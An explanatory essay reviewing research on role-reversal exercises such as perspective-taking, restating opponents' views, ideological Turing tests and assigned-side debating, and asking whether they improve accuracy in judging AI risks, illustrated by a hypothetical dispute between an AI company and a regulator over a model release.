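# Do role-reversal exercises improve judgment in AI risk deliberation?

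## What are role-reversal exercises, and what counts as better judgment?

A role-reversal exercise is a structured task in which a person takes a position, a part or a critical stance that is not their own. For example, a negotiator sums up the other side's demands before answering them, a student argues in a debate for a policy she opposes, an officer plays the enemy commander in a war game, or a manager looks for flaws in her own plan. Mediators, teachers, military staffs and intelligence agencies use these tasks in the hope that people will judge better after setting their own position aside for a while.

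Some people hope role reversal can also improve judgment about AI risks, which range from crimes committed with a chatbot's help to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Companies, regulators and researchers disagree sharply about these dangers. Many have money or a reputation at stake, and they seldom find out quickly who was right. Whether role reversal helps them depends on which exercise they do and on what "better judgment" means.

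### Where the idea came from

The name comes from psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients act out scenes from their lives. According to Kellermann's *Role reversal in psychodrama*, the therapy's founder, Jacob Moreno, began experimenting with swapped roles around 1908 while playing with children in the gardens of Vienna. In a session, a daughter takes her mother's place and copies her posture and manner of speech, while the mother does the same with her. Kellermann distinguishes this reciprocal form, in which both people are present, from a representational form, in which a stand-in plays someone absent. The difference matters outside therapy because an opponent who is present can object to an inaccurate portrayal. Kellermann acknowledges that nobody can reverse roles completely. Moreno thought the technique worked best between people of similar background, which is a drawback for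 a tool meant to bridge differences.

The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers turned a similar idea into a rule for ordinary quarrels in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991; first published in 1952). Each person may make a point only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings to that speaker's satisfaction. Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and peace activist, made the rule part of a code for debate in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. Rapoport's debaters state the opponent's view until the opponent accepts the statement, describe the circumstances in which that view would be correct, and look for ways in which the opponent resembles them.

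Rapoport once hoped that liberals and communists would debate under this code. By 1968, during the Vietnam War, he had decided that it did not suit a conflict with a state at war. An early reply, *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), accepted the principles for disputes between individuals but called them hard to apply even there, citing Rapoport's own comments on the critic's paper as evidence.

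Half a century later, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed making a contest out of restating an opponent's views (Caplan, 2011). He called it the ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, treats a pass as a sign of deep understanding. The contest is harder than following Rapoport's rule, since the pretender has to improvise answers to unannounced questions.

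### Sorting the exercises

An invented example shows how the exercises differ. An AI company plans to release a new model in March. Its safety team has written an argument that the model would be of little use to criminals trying to break into computer systems. A regulator doubts the argument and asks the company to wait three months for more testing. The company's staff estimate a 2% chance that, if the model is released in March, it will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within a year, while the regulator's staff estimate 20%.

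| What the person does | Whose position | Exercises | What the company's staff might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines | An opponent's | Perspective-taking: imagining how a situation looks to someone else, without asking them | Picture the March release as the regulator's staff see it |
| Summarises | An opponent's | Rapoport's restating rule | Explain the case for delay until the regulator's staff accept the summary |
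| Argues | An opponent's | Debating an assigned side; the ideological Turing test | Make the case for delay as if they believed it |
| Acts | Another actor's | Tabletop exercise: a facilitated role-play in which participants make decisions in an unfolding scenario | Play the regulator, a rival company or a criminal gang in the weeks after release |
| Attacks | A critic's | Consider-the-opposite: listing reasons why one's own judgment could be wrong. Premortem: imagining that a plan has already failed and explaining why. Devil's advocate: a group member assigned to argue against the favoured option. Red cell: a unit assigned to think as an adversary or to challenge accepted conclusions | Look for the reasons why a March release could go badly |

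The test of success depends on whose position participants take. When they play a real opponent, the exercise succeeds if they represent the opponent's view fairly. When staff play a criminal gang, which is not a party to the disagreement between company and regulator, the aim is to predict what the gang would do. A critic may argue a position that nobody holds. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured plan whatever they believe, whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view.

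Imagining another party's view also differs from asking them about it, which psychologists call perspective-getting. If the company's staff phone the regulator's office and hear the reasons for a delay, they no longer depend on their own guesses.

Attacking the argument that an AI model is safe counts as role reversal because it puts a person in a critical stance towards a judgment that other people hold. Attacking the model itself does not. Testers hired by a company to do that try to make the model write malicious code or ignore its safeguards, and they learn something about the model. Someone who attacks the argument can accept every test result and still ask whether the conclusion follows, for example whether the testers had as much time and skill as a criminal gang would have, or whether they tried the kind of break-in that worries the regulator. The argument can fail even though the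 model passes every test, because the tests were too easy. It can also survive a failed test, because other safeguards would stop the misuse.

Philosophers have developed a procedure for this kind of attack, but for theories rather than safety claims. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes five steps for an advocate and a critic of a theory to work through. Whether or not the two agree, the collaboration succeeds if it produces insights that go well beyond the existing literature, either as new arguments or as a revised theory and new ideas in its defence.

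### Four outcomes that people run together

Rogers expected restating to shrink differences, "almost surely" bring a labour dispute to a reasonable solution, and move small groups closer to the objective truth. In a commentary on the article's 1991 reprint, John Gabarro of Harvard Business School objected that the scheme rested on an unstated premise, that understanding equals resolution. He wrote that understanding can improve a negotiation but cannot resolve a conflict by itself.

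Rogers's promise mixes at least four outcomes. Understanding is being able to state the other side's view, and the reasons for it, in a form its holders recognise. Movement is a shift of opinion towards the other side. Confidence is how sure people are of their own judgment. Accuracy is how well that judgment matches the facts, including facts nobody will know until later.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, because libertarian economists learn the liberal worldview "as part of the curriculum". He was claiming to understand that worldview without having changed his own. Similarly, the company's staff might come to understand the regulator's reasons, find them weaker than they had feared, and become more confident that March is the right date.

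Agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy. Suppose that after a day of restating each other's views, the company's staff and the regulator's staff both settle on 8%, but thirty out of a hundred releases like this one would lead to a serious attack. The company's staff have moved closer to the true rate and the regulator's staff further from it. The shared figure is less accurate than the simple average of their starting figures, which was 11%. Both sides started too low, so no compromise between them could have been right.

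Experiments on group estimates show the same effect in real people. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn each other's estimates shift towards the common values, so a crowd that starts out biased clusters more tightly around the biased figure. Its members then see a consensus that may be far from the truth.

The exchange does not always do harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Participants first worked alone to estimate quantities with known answers, such as trivia, political facts and economic figures. Those in interacting groups then received some information about the others' estimates and could revise their own. Some groups became more accurate and others less, and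 the distribution of the initial estimates explained much of the difference. When most people guessed low and a few guessed extremely high, groups erred less if some members gained more influence than others, because a plain average gives the extreme guesses too much weight. When the guesses were closer to a bell curve, equal influence produced less error. So even in tasks this simple, convergence alone does not show whether a group has become more accurate.

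### Scoring a forecast

To measure accuracy, researchers need numerical forecasts of events that either happen or do not. They look first at calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely will happen.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take a type of event that happens 70% of the time, and a forecaster who always says 90%. In seven cases out of ten the event happens and she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. In the other three she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her expected score is

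0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 0.21 for a forecaster who says 70%, and 0.22 for one who says 60%. In general, if an event happens with probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, which is 0.21 here. The second term is the penalty for missing the true rate, and it is zero only when she states that rate exactly.

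A role-reversal exercise that lowers people's confidence can improve their expected scores only if they were overconfident. An exercise that brings an overconfident person down from 90% to 60% has overshot, but it still improves her expected score from 0.25 to 0.22. If someone who began at 70% drops to 50%, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as that of the forecaster who always says 90%.

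The score is also meaningful only over many events. Each time the event happens, the forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 and the well-calibrated one scores 0.09. The overconfident forecaster therefore looks better seven times out of ten, and does worse overall only because of the heavy penalties the other three times.

### Why AI risk is hard to judge

AI catastrophes offer no such series of events. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) therefore argues that uncertainty about existential risk from AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Lohn illustrates the difference with a die of which a bettor has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the bettor also does not know what the other three faces show. One third is a reasonable guess for the probability of a star, but anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have one. For well-documented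 events such as computer intrusions, analysts can collect statistics, and randomness can be the larger part of the uncertainty.

A single probability does not show whether a low estimate reflects evidence against a catastrophe or a lack of knowledge. Lohn suggests that experts instead state three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. In one study, a sceptical group and a concerned group gave estimates that differed 250-fold, yet Lohn shows that both could in principle be equally certain of catastrophe, at 0.0005. The sceptics would then have strong evidence against it (0.4995), while the concerned group would have almost none (0.0015) and would be almost entirely uncertain. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the groups' stated reasons point to a real difference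 in belief. Two sides that exchange only percentages could not tell which case they are in, but they might if each had to restate the other's reasons.

The disagreements are also of several kinds. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses a group of language models to analyze the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It pairs optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looks for root disagreements, meaning those that do not follow from another disagreement. On existential risk, 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% facts about the present, and 11% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

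Values accounted for a larger share of the disagreements about AI companions, about a third, though that sample was small. The findings cover what podcast guests said in public, and a company and a regulator with opposing interests may well disagree more over values than the guests did.

A Brier score can grade a forecast but not a value judgment. Even if the company and the regulator agreed on a forecast of 8%, the regulator might still want the delay and the company might not, because they weigh a cyberattack differently against three months of lost sales and lost benefits to users. An exercise could help each side see how the other weighs these things, but no later event would show which side had weighed them correctly.

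The forecast gets little feedback. If the company waits and no attack follows, nobody learns what a March release would have led to. If it releases in March and the year stays quiet, the company's 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the regulator's 20% gets 0.04, where lower is better. The company looks like the better judge, although the regulator's staff also thought a quiet year four times as likely as an attack. If the true risk were 20% each time, fourteen quiet releases in a row would still happen about once in 23 tries. Few companies make fourteen comparable releases before the technology changes, and a catastrophe that could happen only once can't provide a series of outcomes at all. Researchers who want to know whether an exercise makes people more accurate therefore have to test it on questions whose answers become known, and assume that any gain carries over to AI.

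## Does imagining another person's view help people understand it?

Another person's opinion is one of the few things a researcher can check immediately, by asking the person, so perspective-taking is easy to test for accuracy. It is also the least demanding role-reversal exercise, since the company's staff could do it in their own office. For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described eight tests of social insight to 336 people online, and about 68% predicted that an instruction to put oneself in the other person's shoes would raise scores. They ran 25 experiments to test whether perspective-taking improves accuracy.

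### Twenty-five experiments on reading other people

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in a face or posture, picked the word that best described a pair of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone on video was lying. One group read an instruction to adopt the perspective of the person on the screen "as if you were that person", and a control group did not. The score was the number of correct answers.

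The perspective-takers took longer and found the task more difficult, but they got slightly fewer answers right overall. Results varied between experiments. In one with 20 videos of smiles, they averaged 12.2 correct answers against the control group's 13.7, while in a repeat of the same test they averaged 14.1 against 12.4. They also gave lower estimates of their own scores than the control group did, so the exercise did not make them more overconfident.

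Photographs of strangers offer little information about what those people think, so in the next nine experiments participants judged someone they knew or had at least talked to. Romantic partners predicted each other's opinions and taste in activities. Strangers introduced themselves and then guessed which films, jokes or works of art the other would like. In one experiment, business students played a manager and a boss in a performance review, then estimated what the other thought of the manager's chances of promotion.

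Eyal and colleagues scored most of these predictions by the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, the correlation between the two, and the number of exact hits. Perspective-takers had slightly larger gaps than the control group and did about as well on the other two measures. Both groups greatly overestimated how many exact hits they had made.

Across all 25 experiments, the effect on accuracy was *d* = −0.23, so the average perspective-taker scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average control participant. A randomly chosen perspective-taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen control participant about 44% of the time. This loss is small, and Eyal and colleagues put more weight on the lack of improvement, since they had kept looking for a setting where the instruction would help.

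The instruction did make people rely less on their own knowledge. In four of the experiments, participants also read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red one. People who know about the move tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container, but participants told to take another person's perspective made this mistake less.

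Relying less on one's own view helps only when that view is a poor guide to the other person's. Spouses, for example, tend to agree, and Eyal and colleagues cite an older experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's views better by assuming that their partner shared all their opinions. Opponents can also agree on more than they expect, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do about human extinction. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's fears and tries to imagine a very different mind might conclude that LeCun cares less about extinction, and so understand him worse than before.

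### Asking instead of imagining

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. They discussed the answers without using the scale, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a number.

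| What the predictor did first | Average gap between prediction and answer | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

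Asking was bound to produce more accurate predictions than imagining, since the people who asked heard something close to the answers. It is more surprising that asking hardly changed how confident they were. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.6 and people who had imagined rated theirs at 7.1, a difference that could be due to chance. People who feel about as sure after imagining someone's view as after asking have little reason to ask.

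Asking also had a narrow benefit, since people who had asked about half the statements did no better than the control group on the other half. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, so learning whether someone had old-fashioned tastes did not help predict their view of police powers. A regulator's views on cyberattacks and on release dates are probably more closely related, so a few good questions might also help predict answers to others. *Through a Looking Glass Darkly* (Epley and Eyal, 2019), a review of research on how people infer others' thoughts, concluded that imagining another person's view improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances and that asking works most widely.

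Research on political opponents shows how much people know about each other's views without asking. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned Caplan's ideological Turing test into a measure of how accurately people represent the arguments of those they disagree with. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that people generally did quite well. An earlier survey of 256 Americans, described in Nautilus's *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024), found people poor at predicting what particular opponents believe. Both results can be true, because people can know the usual arguments on a public question without knowing what a particular person believes. The company's staff could probably recite the general case for caution about AI, but they would still not know whether this regulator doubts the tests themselves or the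 people who ran them.

### Meeting the other person

Imagining another person's view seems to have more effect when that person is there to correct mistakes. In experiments published in 2015 by the psychologist Hannah Tuller and colleagues, people moderated their views on contested issues after taking an opponent's perspective, but only if they had met the opponent. Political discussion provides that contact. *Seeing the Other Side?* (2020), by the political scientist Lala Muradova, treats perspective-taking as a possible link between discussion and reflective political judgment. Muradova's thesis, *Reasoning Across the Divide*, draws on a laboratory experiment, interviews and survey data. It concludes that talking with other citizens leads people to imagine those citizens' circumstances and feelings, which makes their own political thinking more reflective and less biased.

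Neither line of work tested whether people reached correct conclusions. Reflection means being willing to reconsider, and a reflective person may well keep their original opinion. Discussion gives people new information as well as prompting them to imagine another person's view, so it is hard to say how much the imagining adds. Eyal and colleagues' results with couples suggest that the information matters more.

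People who imagine another person's view without new information about that person have to rely on what they already believe. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases*, a 2020 article, reports the result stated in its title for museum and laboratory studies in which people imagined the perspectives of American Indians. It argues that the exercise may work poorly for non-Native viewers because they often have entrenched biases. Imagining another person's view can still change how people feel about that person. *Effect of Perspective Taking on Moral Judgments* reports three studies in which people described personal quarrels. Those who had to include the other person's thoughts and feelings judged that person's morals differently from those who did not get that instruction, even though they had learned nothing new about the person.

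Rapoport's rule, which requires people to restate an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction, is closer to asking people what they think than to imagining it. The same is true of the exercises in which AI-risk sceptics and worriers had to state each other's case, if each side could object to the other's version.

### Imagining someone with different values

An exercise can also fail to change people's minds because they imagine the opponent well. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) builds on the finding that people who list reasons for a view they oppose tend to become more favorable to it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. Earlier research suggested that first imagining someone who holds the view should strengthen this effect.

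*How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (Kellogg Insight, 2019) describes an experiment with 484 Reddit users who took part in political debates on the site. They rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100, and were then led to expect a discussion of the subject with a 22-year-old white man from Ohio whose politics and opinion on health care were the opposite of their own. The man did not exist, and no discussion took place. All the participants wrote down arguments for the other side, but half first imagined the man's life, interests and feelings. When they rated universal health care again, the ratings of those who had only written arguments had moved by 1.52 points on average, compared with 0.39 points for those who had also imagined the man.

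Both shifts are tiny on a 100-point scale. But the difference between them appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 998 people from another online pool, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*.

The researchers' explanation is that people who argue against their own position without further instructions look for reasons they can accept given their values. A liberal who supports universal health care might write that a hostile government could underfund a public system and leave poor patients worse off. If the same liberal first imagines a conservative, they are more likely to think of an argument about taxes or personal responsibility. Tormala told Waikar (2019), in *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire*, that arguments like the one about underfunding "speak my language". Participants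 who had imagined the opponent rated their arguments as fitting their own values slightly less well than those who had not (3.27 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the ratings are self-reported, so this evidence supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

A further experiment, with about 1,250 people, tested more directly whether clashing values explain why imagining an opponent makes people's views move less. The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. People who only wrote arguments for the other side moved 5.51 points, while people who first imagined an opponent with a different ideology moved 1.72. A third group imagined someone who shared their ideology but disagreed about basic income, and they moved more than either of the other groups, as that explanation predicts.

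Rucker does not claim to know why the like-minded opponent worked so well, but suggests that people may dislike being at odds with their own camp and shift towards it. The shift would then come from loyalty and be little evidence of how good the arguments were. A safety researcher at the AI company who imagines a trusted colleague in favour of delay might come to support it out of loyalty or because the arguments for it are good.

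The experiments also distinguish understanding an opposing view from being persuaded by it. Catapano observed that people who take an opponent's perspective are "actually quite good at it" and write arguments that the other side might really make. For example, an argument about taxes is a poor way to persuade a liberal, but it fairly represents what many conservatives think. If the company's staff want to know why the regulator objects, an argument they find unconvincing may be more useful than one that persuades them.

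More recent evidence on allies and opponents is mixed. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compares encounters with a fellow partisan who disagrees, an opponent who agrees and an opponent who disagrees. After a fellow partisan disagreed, people's own attitudes became less polarised by an estimated 1.8 points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 3.8 to a rise of 0.2, so the true effect could be zero. An opponent's agreement changed people's views of the other party much more. They felt about 5 points warmer towards it and saw the two parties as about 11 points closer on the issue, but their own attitudes barely moved. Participants did not have to imagine another person's view, so the experiment bears only on whose disagreement changes people's attitudes, and on that question it gives Catapano and colleagues weak support at best.

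People can also learn about others' values. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, found that a teaching programme called Perspectives made people more accurate at framing arguments in terms of other people's moral values. That fits the results on asking, since a course gives people information to work from.

### Bargaining, and grabbing

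Negotiators did gain from imagining the other side. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), 76 pairs of business students bargained over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed a job after a long sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so a lower price plus a job would suit both, if they thought of it.

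When buyers were told to think about the seller's thoughts and interests, 76% of pairs (19 of 25) reached a deal, compared with 39% (9 of 23) when buyers were told to concentrate on their own role. Buyers who tried to imagine the seller's feelings reached a deal 54% of the time, which is not reliably different from either figure. Their sellers, however, were the most satisfied with how they had been treated.

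Another experiment used a job negotiation with eight issues. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and vacation time was worth the reverse. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 2,800 points, assuming points fall evenly. If each concedes the issue that matters less to them, each gets 4,000. Recruiters who tried to think from the candidate's position averaged a joint total of 12,150 points out of a possible 13,200, compared with 10,961 for the control group. They also earned more points themselves than control recruiters did. Recruiters who focused on how the candidate felt tended to earn slightly fewer points themselves, and most of the gain went to their candidates.

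Three differences may explain why this kind of instruction helped the negotiators but did not help in Eyal and colleagues' 25 experiments. First, Eyal and colleagues' control groups were already trying to read another mind, because that was the task, while Galinsky's control buyers were thinking about their own role. An instruction can help by getting people to consider the other side at all, even if it does not make their guesses any better. Second, the negotiators could talk. A buyer who wonders why the seller wants to sell can ask, and learn about the boat. In an earlier study in Galinsky and colleagues' paper, which measured students' usual habits, only the buyer's tendency to take perspectives predicted a deal. They explain that the buyer has to draw the information out. Third, they scored deals and points, and a deal can come from a more cooperative mood as well as from better insight.

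Galinsky and colleagues' opening example supports the same conclusion. In October 1962 President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear weapons, which let Nikita Khrushchev claim to have saved the island. Galinsky and colleagues attribute the outcome to perspective-taking, but by their account the idea came from an adviser, Tommy Thompson, who had lived with Khrushchev and knew him well.

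When there is no hidden deal to find, thinking about the other side can lead people to take more for themselves. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked people in competitive situations to divide a limited resource. In one experiment, which the Program on Negotiation describes in *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, the resource was good chocolate chips for a baking contest. Participants who first considered what would be fair for the others named a smaller share as fair for themselves, but then took more, than participants who thought only of their own share.

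People who think about a rival's point of view expect the rival to be selfish, so they take more to protect themselves. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. The effect was smaller in cooperative settings. In a series of competitive negotiations, participants who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. The exercise can also harm relations between colleagues. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) suggest that people who believe they did most of the work on a joint project, and then consider what the others contributed, may notice mainly how little it was. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley warns that imagining the other side can drive countries in conflict further apart.

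The company and the regulator compete over who decides the release date, but neither wants a cyberattack. That leaves room for a trade like the one over bonus and vacation. If the regulator cares most about one kind of test and the company about shipping in March, running that test in February would serve both better than splitting the three months. Ten minutes of imagining the regulator's view could help the company's staff think to ask about this. But if they picture an official who wants to block the release at any cost, Epley and colleagues' results suggest that they will hold firmly to their own position, and they will not find out whether they were right about the official unless they call.

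## Does arguing the other side improve what people believe?

Catapano and colleagues drew on research on self-persuasion that began in the 1950s. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks from a prepared outline while two other students listened. Each speaker argued for a particular forecast, such as how many cinemas would still be in business a few years later. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the forecast than the listeners did.

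Who gave the talk had no effect on what would happen to the cinemas, so the speakers' extra conviction did not make them better informed. If the company's staff argue for delay and the regulator's staff argue for release, their estimates of the chance of a cyberattack could also shift just because of the side they argued.

### Judging arguments before making them

One explanation is that people who have to defend a position search for arguments that support it, which Janis and colleagues called biased scanning. They thought that someone who accepts the role recalls and invents arguments for the position and weighs them with an open mind instead of looking for flaws. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, tested the claim about open-mindedness by stopping the exercise before anyone argued.

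Fifty students at Ohio State University said whether college education should be general or specialised. Greenwald told each of them which side to defend in an essay, regardless of their own opinion, and asked them to judge ten short arguments, five for each side, as valid or invalid. The students never wrote the essays. Greenwald scored their judgments from −10 (every verdict favoured general education) to +10 (every verdict favoured specialised education).

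| What the students expected to do | Supporters of general education | Supporters of specialised education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend their own view | −3.87 | 4.08 | 7.95 |
| Write no essay (48 other students) | −3.44 | 2.00 | 5.44 |
| Argue for the opposite view | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Students who did not expect to write an essay favoured the arguments for their own side, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from each side. Some of their opinions also shifted before they started writing. On a 20-point scale where higher numbers favour specialised education, supporters of general education who were preparing to argue against it ended at 10.2, compared with 7.6 for those with no essay to write. Supporters of specialised education hardly differed (13.1 compared with 13.3).

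Greenwald concluded that "biased scanning" was the wrong name, because the biased students were the ones defending their own view. Leon Festinger's rival theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people who say things they do not believe feel uncomfortable, and ease the discomfort by coming to believe them. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to call a boring task enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the task more highly than those paid twenty dollars, who had a better excuse for the lie. Greenwald's students had not chosen their side and had not yet said anything, so discomfort is an unlikely cause of their even-handedness.

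Even-handed verdicts are correct only if the arguments on each side are equally good. Greenwald gave equal numbers of arguments for each side but had no independent check on which were valid, so the experiment shows that the students became less partisan, but not that they judged better. Greenwald also suspected that the effect was limited to new information, since people who have already rehearsed their objections to an argument may just repeat them. This limit would matter for AI risk, where the company's safety team and the regulator have probably heard most of each other's arguments many times.

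### Debating and writing as an impostor

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) ran Caplan's contest in full as an experiment with 203 students at a large American university. The students had stated their views beforehand on issues such as abortion, affirmative action and mask rules, and said they were willing to discuss them.

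A computer program paired students who agreed and told one of them to argue the opposite side as if they believed it. Both prepared for 25 minutes, with any help they liked, including language models, and then debated for 25 minutes by anonymous text chat. At least three other participants read each exchange and judged who had argued better and whether anyone was pretending. Debaters earned the main bonus only if the judges found them both persuasive and sincere, which discouraged strong arguments that no real opponent would make. In separate sessions, other students wrote a statement for their own side or the opposite one under similar rules, without debating.

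Gamba and colleagues measured students' agreement with the policy on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the camp they liked less on a scale from 0 to 100. They took both measurements before the exercise, right after it, and two to six weeks later. The table gives the changes in standard deviations. A positive number means that students moved away from their original opinion, or felt warmer towards that camp.

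| What the students did | Students | Opinion, right after | Opinion, weeks later | Warmth, right after | Warmth, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposite side | 25 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Debated for the opposite side | 75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wrote for their own side | 27 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Debated for their own side | 76 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

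Students who argued the opposite side moved towards it, and most of the shift remained weeks later. The shift was much larger than the one Catapano and colleagues found among Reddit users. Writing changed opinions at least as much as debating the opposite side, which the Michigan researchers had expected to change them most.

Debating seemed better at producing lasting warmth. Gamba and colleagues suggest that answering a live opponent makes the change stick. Their study can't establish this, because they ran the debates in autumn 2023 and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, with different students who were not randomly assigned to debate or write. Only 118 of the 203 students answered the last survey, including 13 of the 25 who had written for the opposite side. The comparison between arguing one's own side and the opposite side is more reliable, because students were randomly assigned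 a side within every session. Right after the exercise, students on the opposite side had moved further than students on their own side by 0.78 standard deviations in writing and 0.42 in debate. Weeks later, the difference was still 0.78 in writing but only 0.22 in debate, and the debate difference could be due to chance.

One reason for the smaller difference is that students who debated for their own side also moved away from it. Gamba and colleagues attribute this to perspective-getting, because these students heard the other side's arguments from their partner. But the partner agreed with them and was only pretending to hold the opposing view, so the students heard what someone on their own side thought an opponent would say.

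The judges' verdicts did not identify the students who changed. Right after the exercise, students whom the judges found both persuasive and sincere had moved 0.28 standard deviations less than the others. Most other comparisons showed no clear difference between winners and losers. A student can therefore pass as an opponent without being persuaded, as Caplan claimed he could.

Gamba and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their questions had no answer key. They label a shift towards the other side as improvement, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce polarisation. But a student would also count as improved if she started with a correct belief about what a mask rule achieves and wrote a good essay that persuaded her to abandon it.

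### When chance decides the side

Some questions that come up in debates have correct answers. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to propose or oppose it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without research. Everyone knows the assignment is random, so it gives them no evidence about which side is right.

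Before and after the debates, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win in most of the other rooms, and divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and a charity aligned with one side of the motion.

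At the start of the tournament, future proposers and opposers gave the same probabilities. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposers rated the factual claims that favored their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than opposers did. They were also about 6 points more confident that proposers would win in other debates. The two groups' donations barely differed.

Then each side spent an hour listening to the other. Afterwards the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points and the gap in confidence was 8, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The gap in donations grew from a tenth to a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale. The debaters had paid attention, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. At the two tournaments where the researchers asked again the next day, the factual gap was still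 about 80% of its size right after the debate.

The debates did narrow the gap between debaters with different politics. Beforehand, debaters whose politics favored a motion rated factual claims supporting it as 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterward, the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that the debate reinforced the assigned side, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics. So the hour-long debate may have weakened the opinions people arrived with while preserving those they adopted when assigned a side 15 minutes beforehand.

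A one-sided search for arguments accounts for part of the shift. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In the researchers' analysis, this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% in confidence and 58% in donations. This fits the first part of Janis's idea, that people recall and invent supporting arguments, but leaves most of the change in factual beliefs unexplained.

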